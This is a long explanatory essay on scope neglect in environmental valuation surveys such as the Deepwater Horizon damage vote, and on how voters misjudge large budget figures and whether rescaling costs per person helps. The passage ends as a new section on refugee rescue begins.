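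The panel took the evidence of scope neglect seriously. Its members expected people to pay a little less for each further batch of birds, but found it hard to see why someone who would pay a good deal to save the first 2,000 would pay nothing more to save another 198,000. They conceded that the percentages in that questionnaire might partly explain this result. They also argued that answers had to be consistent because nobody can check a figure for passive use against a market price, and without consistency there is no reason to think the answers measure anything.

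Arrow and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a good survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages. They set out strict guidelines, most of which Alaska's team had already followed. Researchers should interview people in person if possible, ask for a yes or no vote on a stated tax, remind people of similar places that remain unharmed, and choose the more cautious option when in doubt. A survey's designers would have to prove it reliable, and the panel listed several faults that would make it unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" ("insult" here means damage).

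The report did not define "inadequate". Researchers generally checked only whether people valued a larger programme more by a statistically significant amount. With a big enough sample, even a tiny increase can be significant. Members of the panel objected to this reading in 1994. In a passage quoted by Dugstad and colleagues, they wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", and that deciding whether values respond implausibly little to scope is a judgement call that depends on the context.

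The panel also rejected within-person tests. It worried that asking one person about several sizes of spill would itself prompt different answers. But its main proposal for research relied on comparisons. The government would value a few reference spills, perhaps with a jury of experts, and people in later surveys would say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent "Standard Spill A". Market researchers had found that people are better at saying which product they prefer than how much they would pay. The proposal also fits the work on evaluability, since a reference spill would give people something to judge the new one against. However, it would bring back some of the prompting that the panel wanted to avoid.

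### The Deepwater Horizon vote

In April 2010 a well under the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. It released 134 million gallons of oil, about twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. Work on a valuation survey for the Gulf's public trustees began the next month. Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors published the results in 2017. The co-authors included Carson and several others from Alaska's team, and Kevin Boyle from the bird study.

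Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults at home. They described the Gulf before the accident, the harm from the spill, and a plan to prevent the same harm, which another spill would otherwise cause within 15 years. Under the plan, companies would drill a relief well alongside every new well, so that engineers could stop a blowout in days instead of months (Kiderra 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*). Each person then voted for or against the plan at a one-time household tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435.

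A vote of this kind gives people a reason to be truthful. Suppose the plan is worth $100 to a household. If the tax is $65, a no vote risks losing something worth $100 to save $65. If the tax is $135, a yes vote risks paying more than the plan is worth. This holds only if people care about the result, think their answer might influence it, and expect to have to pay. Economists call such a vote consequential. To make the vote feel consequential, the team sent each household a letter on Department of Commerce letterhead, which said that the study mattered for policy, and interviewers went over the letter again at the door. The questionnaire also said that the government had not yet decided on the plan and would need new taxes to carry it out.

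For the scope test, the team assigned people at random to one of two descriptions of the harm. The smaller set of injuries covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The larger set added harm to bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | Voted for the plan, smaller set | Voted for the plan, larger set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
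| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% | 5.5 points |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% | 5.3 points |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% | 2.4 points |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% | 6.3 points |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% | 3.9 points |

A yes at $65 shows only that a household would pay at least $65, and Bishop and colleagues assumed no more than that. For the larger set of injuries, the 28.1 per cent of households that would pay $435 count as $435 each. The 6.5 per cent that would pay $265 but not $435 count as $265, and the 42.3 per cent that would refuse even $15 count as $0. The average across all households is about $152, and the published figure is $153. For the smaller set, the published figure is $136, a few dollars above what the percentages in the table give, perhaps because of how the team weighted its sample.

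Multiplying $153 by 112,647,215 households gives $17.2 billion. About four fifths of that comes from the 28 per cent who said they would pay the highest tax offered. The figure is conservative in that some of them would presumably have paid more, but it also depends heavily on whether they would actually have paid what they said.

In the scope test, respondents who were told of more harm were more likely to vote in favour. Support was higher at every tax amount, averaging 41 per cent for the larger set and 37 per cent for the smaller one, a gap that chance would very rarely produce with samples of this size. Random assignment and a national sample make this much better evidence than a questionnaire in a shopping mall. The $17 difference in dollar value is less certain, because the published standard errors are consistent with anything from about zero to $35.

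The test also doesn't show whether a $17 difference is large enough. Nationally, it comes to $1.9 billion for the dolphins, corals, snails, young fish and turtles, compared with $15.3 billion for the marshes, birds and recreation trips. These injuries have no common unit, so nobody can say how much worse the larger set is. If it was an eighth worse, people responded in full proportion, but if it was twice as bad, the elasticity is 0.17, lower than in the British road survey. People asked about only the smaller set may also have heard about dead dolphins on the news and voted with them in mind, which would have narrowed the gap.

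The economics blog Conversable Economist remarked that support for the larger set did not look much higher, and questioned whether the design had favoured the figure the lawyers were likely to reach. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for natural resources, about half of the $17.2 billion the survey implied. The whole settlement, $20.8 billion, was fairly close to the survey's figure but also covered other claims. The interviews had ended nearly two years earlier, and the trustees had the estimates before they settled. Their deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what difference the survey made.

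### How large a response is large enough

William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, returned to this problem with Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012). They argued that a significant difference does not show that people responded by the right amount. They found only three published scope tests that would let them judge the amount.

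They proposed an adding-up test. Suppose a household would pay at most $60 for improvement A. Once A is in place and the household has paid its $60, it would pay at most $25 more for B. The most it would pay for both together should then be $85.

The reasoning needs very little theory. Write U for how well off the household is and y for its income. Three equations define the amounts:

- U(A, y − 60) = U(neither, y), because $60 is the most it would pay for A.
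- U(A and B, y − 60 − 25) = U(A, y − 60), because $25 is the most it would then pay for B.
- Putting these together, U(A and B, y − 85) = U(neither, y), so $85 is the most it would pay for both.

The test is demanding because it already allows for diminishing returns. The household might offer $50 for B alone and only $25 for B after A, and still pass. The test has to use the value of B after A, because adding $50 to the $60 for A would give $110, and comparing that with the $85 for both would make a consistent household look inconsistent.

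*An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) applied the test by reusing a 2009 survey about a river and lake in Oklahoma polluted by poultry litter. The state could treat the water with alum, which would return the river to its 1960 condition in about 10 years instead of 50, and the lake in about 20 instead of 60. The three economists split this programme into four parts and asked separate groups to value either the whole or one part. One part, for example, would restore the lake in 50 years instead of 60, with the river recovering in 10 years either way.

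The values of the four parts of the clean-up programme added up to about three times the value of the whole. Two of the parts each had a value that the researchers could not distinguish statistically from that of the whole programme. If households valued the whole programme at $100 each, valuing the four parts separately and adding the results would give about $300 per household.

John Whitehead, an economist at Appalachian State University, replied in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test..."* (Whitehead, 2017) that this was not an adding-up test at all. He pointed out that the people who value B must first learn that they have received A and paid for it. In the Oklahoma survey, respondents paid nothing for the earlier improvements, which came about naturally after a ban on spreading litter. In the example above, this is like asking about B without first taking the $60. Desvousges and colleagues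 had argued that such payments were too small a share of income to matter. Whitehead answered that people may keep a separate budget for the environment. A $100 payment is only 0.2 per cent of a $50,000 income, but half of a $200 budget for good causes.

He is right that the procedure left out the payment. His other complaint, that people valued each part without considering what they already had, is less convincing, because people given the lake version were told plainly that the river would recover. The missing payment would therefore have to explain most of the gap, and it could do so only if a single clean-up uses up much of what a household is prepared to spend on the environment. The answers would then be consistent but less useful in court, because the value of a lake would depend on whether people had recently paid for another lake. People surveyed about one programme on its own would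 nearly always have their whole environmental budget still to spend. The NOAA panel had made a similar point when it doubted that an average household would pay even $5 each to prevent all the environmental harms that a survey could describe.

The dispute is also about statistics. The votes in the 2015 data were noisy, and support did not always fall as the price rose. In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test..."*, Whitehead estimated the values in three other ways, and in two of them found no statistically significant difference between the sum of the parts and the whole. Noisy data can hide a real difference, so this weakens the original result more than it supports the opposite one. In 2020, Desvousges and colleagues found a mistake in his comment and alleged eleven more. Whitehead (2024) corrected the mistake, reported the same conclusions, and defended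 most of the other choices they had criticized as standard practice. A separate dispute concerned the 2012 paper, which had called the response to scope in the 2009 Oklahoma survey too small. The team behind that survey replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the critics had misread it.

*Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) proposes reporting the scope elasticity and asking whether it is plausible. It argues that the adding-up test checks whether answers are consistent, but is a poor measure of whether the response to scope is large enough to matter. Elasticity is easy to calculate from an ordinary scope test, without a complicated story about programmes that people have already bought. Whitehead simulated two simple equations for willingness to pay to see what range to expect. Dugstad and colleagues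 report that 95 per cent of the elasticities fell between 0.63 and 1.00 with a straight-line equation and between 0.18 and 0.97 with a curved one. The elasticities he calculated from earlier surveys, including several that critics had attacked, fell within the range his simulations suggested.

This is sensible to report, but it is a lenient test. A range from 0.18 to almost 1 rules out very little, and it comes from equations that Whitehead chose. People's answers can also be inconsistent even when the elasticity is respectable. Suppose a household would pay $10 × Q^0.2 to save Q thousand birds, which means an elasticity of 0.2 at every size. It would pay $15.85 for ten thousand birds and $25.12 for a hundred thousand. After paying for the first ten thousand, it should pay only $2.36 for the next ten thousand. If it would offer another $15 instead, its elasticity is still 0.2, but it fails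 the adding-up test badly. Low elasticities are reasonable for people who really would lose interest that quickly, but an ordinary scope test does not show whether they would.

### Reviews, and a rainforest in a headset

Reviews differ on how often surveys pass even the basic test. According to Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, James Burrows and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of non-use values in 2017 and found that 27 had failed a between-person scope test. Seven of the eleven forest studies showed scope neglect. The overall failure rate, nearly half, is much higher than the one Heberlein and colleagues had found in Carson's list.

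In a 2020 paper on diagnosing scope neglect, Ana Faria Lopes and Gorm Kipperberg discussed four main explanations. People may value further units less, know too little about the place, pay for the warm glow of giving, or get too little detail to picture the difference between a small programme and a large one. A better questionnaire might help with the lack of detail and perhaps with the lack of knowledge, but it should not change the answers of someone who places little value on additional wetland.

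Dugstad and colleagues examined ten choice experiments from environmental economics and found that only three discussed scope at all. Four used the straight-line equation that fixes the elasticity at 1. Another four didn't fix the elasticity in advance, and the results of three of those implied elasticities below 1. In the fourth, on forests lost to climate change, willingness to pay rose faster than the loss, which can be reasonable if the last stretches of forest matter more than the first.

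In an experiment at the London School of Economics, Vincent Chung tested the idea that people need a better picture. He assigned 246 people, about two thirds of them students, to a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest, either in a virtual reality headset or as a video on a tablet. For the headset group he heated the room to 32°C, raised the humidity and added the smell of wet soil. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed to show how much forest two conservation programmes would protect, one covering 20 per cent of the Amazon and the other 50 per cent. Everyone then said how much they would give to each. Half of them gave binding answers, since Chung picked one of their two amounts at random and they had to donate it to the conservation charity WWF.

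| Presentation and payment | Mean for 20% | Mean for 50% | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, hypothetical | £12.00 | £21.35 | 0.62 |
| Headset, real | £2.33 | £4.03 | 0.58 |
| Video, hypothetical | £10.34 | £17.53 | 0.64 |
| Video, real | £2.27 | £3.56 | 0.53 |

Overall, the elasticity was 0.59 with the headset and 0.58 with the video. People in the headset group felt much more as if they were in the forest, but as a group they were no more sensitive to scope. Those in the group who felt most present did respond more to the size of the programme, though they may just have been paying more attention. Chung recommends video for most surveys, which is far cheaper.

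He also concludes that good visual presentation can overcome scope neglect, but the design cannot show this because no group read a plain text description for comparison. Everyone also valued both programmes, an arrangement the NOAA panel had rejected. Two lines of text without pictures might also have produced elasticities near 0.6.

People offered about five times as much when payment was hypothetical as when it was real, yet the elasticity hardly changed. An estimate can therefore respond quite well to scope and still be several times too high. If a trustee multiplied the hypothetical figures by the number of households in a country, the total would be too high by the same factor.

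## Millions, billions and trillions: how voters judge the cost of government programmes

The Deepwater Horizon survey produced a total of $17.2 billion, which is small compared with national budgets. Politicians regularly ask voters to support programmes that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and sometimes trillions. A billion is a thousand million and a trillion is a thousand billion, so anyone who confuses two of these words is wrong by a factor of at least a thousand.

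Many people are unsure what the words mean. Curtice (2025), in *Three things you need to know to communicate the public finances*, cites a poll in which most people in Britain did not know how many millions make a billion. (The 17 per cent who answered "a million million" gave a meaning the word once had in Britain.) Even people who know the definition can have little sense of how much bigger a billion is than a million.

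### Where a million belongs

Psychologists measure people's sense of large numbers by asking them to mark where a number belongs on a line with labelled ends. In 2013 David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin gave American adults a line from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs almost at the left-hand end, because it is a thousandth of a billion. According to the science magazine Nautilus, about half of the participants placed the numbers fairly well, but about 35 per cent put a million near the middle. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016), which Landy co-wrote, puts the size of this second group at 40 per cent.

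The people who put a million in the middle of the line between a thousand and a billion spread the other numbers evenly across each half, as if thousand, million and billion were equal steps, like one, two and three. A logarithmic scale, on which every multiplication by ten covers the same distance, would also put a million in the middle, because it is three multiplications by ten from each end. Many psychologists think the mind represents numbers in roughly this way, but these people's placement of the other numbers did not fit such a scale. The table shows how far along the line a number falls under each rule.

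| Number | Correct position | Logarithmic scale | Equal steps between the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Both mistaken rules put a million in the same place, but they differ on nearly every other number. A logarithmic scale shrinks all differences between large numbers. Someone who uses equal steps can compare 2 million with 800 million quite accurately and goes wrong only when the word changes, such as from million to billion. Many of Landy's participants treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same, and writing the numbers out with all their zeros did not help.

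This matters for budgets because a single agency usually costs billions, while total spending is in trillions. On a line from a thousand to a trillion, a person who spaced a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion equally would put a billion two thirds of the way along. An example in Nautilus is the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States. It received about $7.5 billion in 2016, or 0.2 per cent of a $3.54 trillion budget, but such a person would see it as a major expense.

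Landy, Arthur Charlesworth and Erin Ottmar later found that people who place numbers accurately on a line are also influenced by words such as "million" and "billion". In *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, most or all participants showed breaks in their placements near the points where the word changes. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers that shared a word, while inaccurate ones shifted their marks towards the centre of each category.

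The samples in the 2013 study were small, and not every later study agrees with it. *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* describes an experiment in which people were no worse at placing millions on a number line than thousands. But the line stopped at 100 million, so the experiment did not test the step from millions to billions, and participants may have ignored the final zeros. *Money counts* reviews the argument that people use strategies such as working out proportions to place the numbers, in which case their marks do not reveal a mental scale. This dispute hardly matters for politics, because a bad strategy for judging a billion would do as much harm as a distorted scale.

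Guay and colleagues tested whether people who misplace large numbers on a number line also misjudge spending cuts. They asked 52 students at the University of Richmond to read news reports about cuts and rate how large the impact was. One report described a cut of $58 billion when the federal deficit was $1.33 trillion. Of the students whose number-line marks were badly wrong, 30 per cent called a cut of about 5 per cent "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the more accurate students.

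Half the students then spent ten minutes on an exercise. Each held a five-foot piece of string, long enough for a billion bacteria side by side, and coloured in the part that a million bacteria would cover. On average they coloured about six inches, but the right answer is a sixteenth of an inch. Afterwards these students rated budget cuts as less important, and still did eight weeks later, while the other students' ratings hardly changed.

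The students who skipped the exercise also improved on the number line, and Guay and colleagues could not statistically distinguish their improvement from that of the students who did it. Greater accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why only the students who did the exercise changed their ratings. The exercise had just taught them that a quantity with an impressive name can be a tiny part of something larger. They may simply have applied that lesson to the next question, though the lesson would still be useful to a voter.

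People can also learn to place these numbers more accurately on a line. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students' marks were off by an average of 12 millimetres at the scale of millions and 23 millimetres at the scale of billions. After a classroom activity with feedback, their errors for billions fell to about the level of their errors for millions.

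### The same support at a thousand times the price

Saiewitz and Piercey (2019), in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, tested whether voters notice when "million" becomes "billion". They described a federal spending proposal to fund job training, unemployment benefits and infrastructure. Participants who read that it would cost $718 million and those who read that it would cost $718 billion supported it equally.

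Other participants read the same costs divided by the number of American households, which gave $5.74 or $5,744. They were significantly less willing to support the expensive version. Saiewitz and Piercey then showed the household figures to the participants who had seen only totals, and their support for the expensive version also dropped. The two accounting professors explain in The Conversation that liberals liked the proposal more than conservatives did on average, but dividing the cost made both groups more sensitive to it.

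This is a clearer mistake than offering the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A person may have reasons to value the larger number of birds no more than the smaller, but hardly anyone is indifferent between paying $718 million and $718 billion for the same provisions. Some participants may have assumed that the more expensive version would create more jobs or build more roads. But if that had been the main reason, the household figures should not have lowered support, because they described the same proposal.

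The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem was a poor sense of size and how much was careless reading. The two totals had the same digits and differed by one letter, so a participant who skimmed could easily have missed the difference. The difference between $5.74 and $5,744 is much harder to miss. The drop in support among people who saw both kinds of figure is also less impressive than it looks, since showing someone the cost a second time strongly hints that it should matter.

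### Four experiments on smaller units

Rescaling means expressing a large figure in smaller units, such as dollars per person. *Big Numbers Blur Policy Ambitions* (Kish, 2022) traces the largest set of experiments on it to the argument over Donald Trump's plan to spend $10 billion on a border wall. Gretchen Chapman, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that people on both sides had strong opinions about the $10 billion and wondered whether any of them could picture that much money.

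Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*. They recruited Americans who did small paid tasks on the website Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to see either national totals or smaller figures.

| Experiment | People | Measure | National totals | Smaller figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic relief | 392 | Rise in rated effectiveness (0 to 100) when the amount was 20 times larger | 10 points | 36 points |
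| 2a. Ranking from memory, dollars per person | 401 | Pairs in the correct order, out of 28 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| 2b. Ranking from memory, "capitol domes" | 399 | Pairs in the correct order, out of 28 | 18.3 | 19.9 |
| 3. Choosing what to fund | 399 | Choices of the cheaper programme | 63% | 69% |

In the first experiment, in spring 2020, each person read about one relief measure and rated how well it would deal with the economic damage from Covid-19. The measure was either a national package of $100 billion or $2 trillion, or a payment to each taxpayer of $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases, but ratings differed much more between the two payments than between the two packages.

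On a logarithmic scale, a twentyfold increase looks equally large wherever it starts. Since it looked smaller among the national totals, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues argue that people's mental scale must be even more compressed than a logarithmic one.

The comparison cannot support this claim, because the payments did not equal each person's share of the national packages. Shared among all Americans, $100 billion would have come to about $300 each and $2 trillion to about $6,000, each a quarter of the corresponding payment in the experiment. Paying everyone $24,000 would have cost about $8 trillion. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of relief were not equivalent, and say they compare amounts only within each kind. But their claim about the shape of the scale depends on comparing the gap between amounts in one kind with the gap in the other.

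A simpler explanation is that most adults know roughly what $1,200 and $24,000 would do for a family that has lost its wages, and rightly think the second far more effective, but don't know what a national package of $100 billion or $2 trillion can do. This is a difference in evaluability and isn't evidence of how the mind spaces numbers. The equal-steps rule doesn't fit the result either. Under that rule, $1,200 and $24,000 are both close to the thousand mark, while $100 billion and $2 trillion are nearly a whole step apart, so people should have distinguished the national packages better than the family amounts.

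The next two experiments had right and wrong answers. Participants learned the names of eight government programmes, saw the cost of each for three seconds, then ranked all eight by cost from memory. A perfect ranking earned a $5 bonus. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, and a person who guessed would get 14 in the right order on average. Some participants saw national totals and others saw the cost per person, with $1 per person for every $300 million in total cost.

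People who saw the cost per person got 19.2 pairs right, compared with 17.9 for those who saw totals. The researchers repeated the experiment with a unit nobody had seen before, to test whether people did better merely because dollars per person are familiar. They defined a "capitol dome" as $20 million, an estimate of what the materials in the dome of the US Capitol cost, so a $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. Giving costs in domes helped at least as much as giving them in dollars per person.

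This test shows that rescaling works even when people don't imagine paying the money themselves. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that smaller numbers are easier to tell apart. But rescaling also removed the mix of millions and billions in the national totals, which had required participants to remember both a number and a word. Someone who remembered "600" and "3" but forgot the words would have ranked $600 million above $3 billion. In dollars per person, those programmes cost $2 and $10, and a larger number always means a larger cost. Domes have the same advantage. A version of the test that showed $3 billion as "$3,000 million" would separate the two explanations.

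The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments in *How public finances are communicated* to use the same unit, such as millions, throughout, because people find it easier to compare 2 million with 800 million than with 2 billion. It also recommends generous rounding. In one study, people recalled 68 per cent of round numbers and 47 per cent of precise ones.

In the last experiment, participants saw eight pairs of programmes and chose which one in each pair to fund. One programme cost millions and the other billions. In half of the pairs, the two programmes had the same purpose and the same grade for effectiveness, as with wind power and solar power, both graded A−. People chose the cheaper programme 63 per cent of the time when they saw total costs and 69 per cent when they saw costs per person.

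Anyone who knows that a billion is more than a million could have found the cheaper programme in every pair, so ignorance of the words can't explain most choices of the more expensive one. Some of those choices were reasonable. In half of the pairs, the programmes differed in purpose and grade, which gave people grounds to prefer the more expensive one. Even with equal grades, a person might expect a solar programme with a budget of billions to build more than a wind programme with a budget of millions. Showing the cost in dollars per person probably made some people give the price more weight, though people could already see the price.

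Rescaling produced real but modest gains. The effect was in the same direction in all four experiments, which were randomised and preregistered. Rescaling helped even in the last three, where participants could compare several programmes, which usually makes people more sensitive to size. But it added only about one and a half correct pairs out of 28, and nearly a third of the pairs remained in the wrong order. In the funding experiment, it changed about one choice in fifteen. The difference was far larger in the first experiment, but there the smaller figures described a different policy.

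### One large expense in four forms

As an example of rescaling, the table applies current figures to the two relief packages from the first experiment. The United States has about 342 million residents, and the federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. The table also compares the packages with another use of the money, the Department of Education's 2025 budget, which YouGov's *Budget Experiment* (2025) gives as $79 billion.

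| Form | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Per resident | $292 | $5,848 |
| Share of one year's federal spending | 1.4% | 29% |
| Per year, if spread over ten years | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Time it would fund the Department of Education | 15 months | 25 years |

The second amount is 20 times the first in every row, so none of these forms exaggerates the gap between the packages, but each lets people compare it with something different.

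In dollars per resident, the cost of each package is on the scale of a household bill. The smaller one costs about as much as a big trip to the supermarket, and the larger one as much as several months' rent. The figure doesn't show who pays, when they pay, or whether the government will raise taxes or borrow. It also depends on whether the total is divided among residents or households. An average household has about two and a half people, so the larger package costs about $15,000 per household, which sounds much worse than $5,848 per resident although the total is the same.

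A share of federal spending is better for judging how much a package matters to the budget. The smaller package is a minor item, while the larger would take more than a quarter of what the government spends in a year. But a percentage hides the fact that 1.4 per cent of the budget is still $100 billion, and it doesn't show whether the money does any good.

Spreading the cost over ten years makes sense for a programme that lasts ten years, because people can then compare it with annual budgets and incomes. Spread this way, the larger package would take about 3 per cent of annual spending at current levels. Dividing the cost by ten would be misleading for emergency relief that the government pays out within months, because it would make that year's cost look ten times smaller than it was.

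Comparing a package's cost with another use of the money shows what a country might give up, and $2 trillion looks very large when it could run a federal department for a generation. This kind of comparison gives the writer the most freedom to steer the reader. The defence budget for 2026 is $891 billion, according to YouGov, so the smaller package would pay for about six weeks of defence. An opponent could compare the package with the Department of Education's budget and a supporter could compare it with the defence budget, and both comparisons would be accurate.

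Combining the forms gives even more freedom. If the larger package ran for ten years, an opponent could say it costs $15,000 per household, and a supporter could reply that it costs each resident $1.60 a day. The OECD notes that politicians and campaigners exploit people's difficulty with such figures, for instance by adding up several years to make an investment plan sound more ambitious or a debt more frightening. A careful account would give at least the total, the period and one comparison that the writer did not choose for effect. It would also give the cost per result, such as dollars per job saved, because dividing the total by people or days does not show this.

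### Trivial sums and equal bills

Dividing by the population makes almost any waste look trivial. If the US government wasted $165 million, the loss would be 48 cents per resident. Other kinds of rescaling have the same effect. Scientific American's *Millions, Billions, Trillions* suggests treating a million dollars as one cent, so that a billion becomes $10 and a trillion $10,000. On this scale, the rescue of the insurance company AIG after the 2008 crash cost $1,250, and the bonuses the government recovered from AIG's executives came to $1.65.

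The article uses these figures to show, correctly, that the bonuses were a tiny part of the rescue. But $165 million is enough to pay 1,650 people $100,000 each. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a small cost may make people think a programme's benefits are small too. Cents per resident are an accurate measure of the burden on taxpayers but the wrong measure of waste, which depends on what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

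Another objection is that people may read $5,744 per household as a bill they will personally receive. Households don't pay equal shares of federal taxes, and some of the revenue comes from companies. The average figure could lead a poor family to oppose a proposal that would cost it very little.

Saiewitz and Piercey raise this problem themselves in The Conversation. They reply that their participants became more sensitive to cost because they understood its size, not because they felt personally liable. The capitol domes offer some independent support, since a cost expressed in domes doesn't suggest a personal tax bill. But the domes only helped people remember costs, and people may still think of their own share when they decide what to support.

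Who pays affects support. The political scientist Sam Zacher surveyed 1,201 Americans in 2022 and 2023 about economic policies, stating explicitly who would bear the cost. PsyPost's *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* reports that they favoured such programmes when the rich would pay or the costs were not visible. An average cost per household leaves out who pays. Reports can add this information, for example by also giving the cost to a family on a typical income.

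### A budget with no baseline

Voters who understand how large a billion is may still not know whether it is a lot for a government to spend. Foreign aid is the best-known case. The IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, notes that aid has been 1 per cent of US federal spending or less, while Americans have believed for decades that it takes a large portion. The economist Dean Baker wrote for the media watchdog FAIR in 2019 that people typically guess 20 to 30 per cent for foreign aid and for programmes such as food stamps. The true shares were then 0.4 per cent for aid and 1.5 per cent for food stamps.

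Showing people current budgets can quickly change their opinions about spending. In May 2025 YouGov asked 1,149 Americans whether funding for various federal agencies should rise or fall, after showing a random half of them a chart of agency budgets. Without the chart, 36 per cent wanted to spend more on defence and 15 per cent wanted to spend less. With it, 18 per cent wanted to spend more and 39 per cent wanted to spend less. Support for more spending on education was 47 per cent without the chart and 57 per cent with it. For most other agencies the chart made little difference.

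This result is less of a success for context than it looks, because the bars in the chart add up to only about $1.6 trillion, less than a quarter of federal spending. The chart left out the largest items, including Social Security pensions and interest on the debt. It showed $127 billion for the Department of Health and Human Services, although that department also runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, which cost far more than a trillion dollars a year. Defence took up more than half of the chart but is only about 12 per cent of federal spending. Many respondents presumably came away with a worse idea of the whole budget than they had before. The experiment is good evidence that people use a baseline when they have one, even if it is a bad one.

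### What else the money could do

The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative a person gives up by making it. Lucas (2015), in *Out of Sight, out of Mind*, gives the example of a shopper choosing between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. A sensible shopper would buy the $1,000 stereo only if its extra features were worth more to them than anything else the $300 could buy, such as music. Studies suggest that consumers often don't consider these alternatives unless reminded of them. When reminded, they tend to spend less or choose the cheaper product.

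Gary Lucas, a law professor, argues that voters are even more prone to this neglect than shoppers. Unlike shoppers, voters who support a new programme hand over no money at that moment, and the chance that one vote will decide an election is close to zero. Lucas quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's calculation that if a vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive, voting to raise one's own taxes by $1,000 has an expected cost of one cent. Voters therefore have little reason to work out what a programme displaces.

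Opportunity cost neglect and scope neglect are different mistakes, but they make each other worse. Someone who cannot tell $718 million from $718 billion has no way to judge what else the government could do with the money. The easiest way to understand how large the sum is would be to compare it with those alternatives, which people who neglect opportunity costs don't do.

A poll in February 2026 shows the pattern Lucas describes. YouGov (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans wanted to cut federal spending and 28 per cent to raise it. But 74 per cent wanted to spend more on veterans, 69 per cent on Social Security, 67 per cent on Medicare and 64 per cent on aid to the poor. A person could consistently hold several of these views, for example by wanting deep cuts elsewhere. But it is hard to see where most people would find those cuts, since pensions and health care are the biggest items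 in the budget.

Lucas concludes that the neglect inflates demand for public spending and strengthens the case for limited government. But it can also work in the other direction, because voters may overlook what a spending cut would take away. In May 2026, 46 per cent of people answering YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) supported cutting non-military discretionary spending, the civilian programmes that Congress funds year by year, from about $733 billion to $660 billion, while 29 per cent opposed the cut. The question did not mention that this budget pays for veterans' hospitals and environmental protection, on which majorities had wanted to spend more three months earlier. Lucas has good evidence that people neglect alternatives, but whether this makes government too large depends on whether they more often forget what spending displaces or what cuts take away.

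Polls could correct for some of this by asking people to choose between two uses of the same sum, such as spending $73 billion on specified civilian programmes or cutting taxes by that amount. The answers would still depend on which programmes the pollster named.

### Newsrooms, and errors of a thousandfold

Baker thinks journalists could provide most of the context voters need to judge these costs. He argues that readers who are told food stamps cost $70 billion a year learn only that the programme is expensive, and that dividing by the total budget takes a few seconds and shows it is a small item. Reporters also leave out the period a figure covers. Baker met educated people who thought the 2017 tax cut cost $1.5 trillion in a single year. The figure covered ten years and came to about 2.7 per cent of federal spending over that time.

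In 2013 Margaret Sullivan, the public editor of the *New York Times*, and David Leonhardt, its Washington editor, agreed with a campaign that made this complaint. Baker says that nothing changed, though no editor defended the existing practice to him, and he blames inertia. Like cents per resident, however, shares of the budget make almost any programme look small, because nearly everything a government does is a small share of $7 trillion. They are most useful for correcting a belief that some programme takes up much of the budget, which is what Baker wants them for.

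Dan Goldstein and Jake Hofman of Microsoft and the computer scientist Pablo Barrio collected sentences that put numbers from *New York Times* articles into perspective. One of the most popular was that the 300 million firearms in the United States amount to about one for every person. Nautilus reports that such sentences helped people remember unfamiliar numbers, estimate numbers they had not seen, and notice when someone had altered a figure.

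Noticing altered figures is useful because thousandfold errors do get into print. In a March 2021 interview, President Joe Biden put the cost of a Central American initiative at almost $800 billion. The correct figure, according to Boyce-Jacino and colleagues, was $750 million. The OECD cites a 1982 news agency report about a rise in the limit on US federal debt to $1.143 trillion, which gave the debt itself as $1,070,241,000, three digits short. The $1.9 trillion relief bill of 2021 appears once as a "$1.9 billion bill" in an article by Saiewitz and Piercey that explains the problem to the public.

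In February 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, led by Elon Musk, had listed a cancelled immigration-enforcement contract as a saving of $8 billion. The contract was worth $8 million. Both sums are far beyond everyday experience, so someone who looked only at the number had no particular reason to doubt it. The error would have been obvious to anyone who compared the number with the annual budget of the agency that had signed the contract, which was close to $8 billion.

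## Saving 4,500 refugees from a small camp or a large one

Comparing a cost with the whole budget helps voters see whether it is large. People judge efforts to save lives similarly, by comparing the number saved with the number in danger. Many prefer to save a larger share of a group even when another option would save as many people or slightly more. Psychologists call this proportion dominance.

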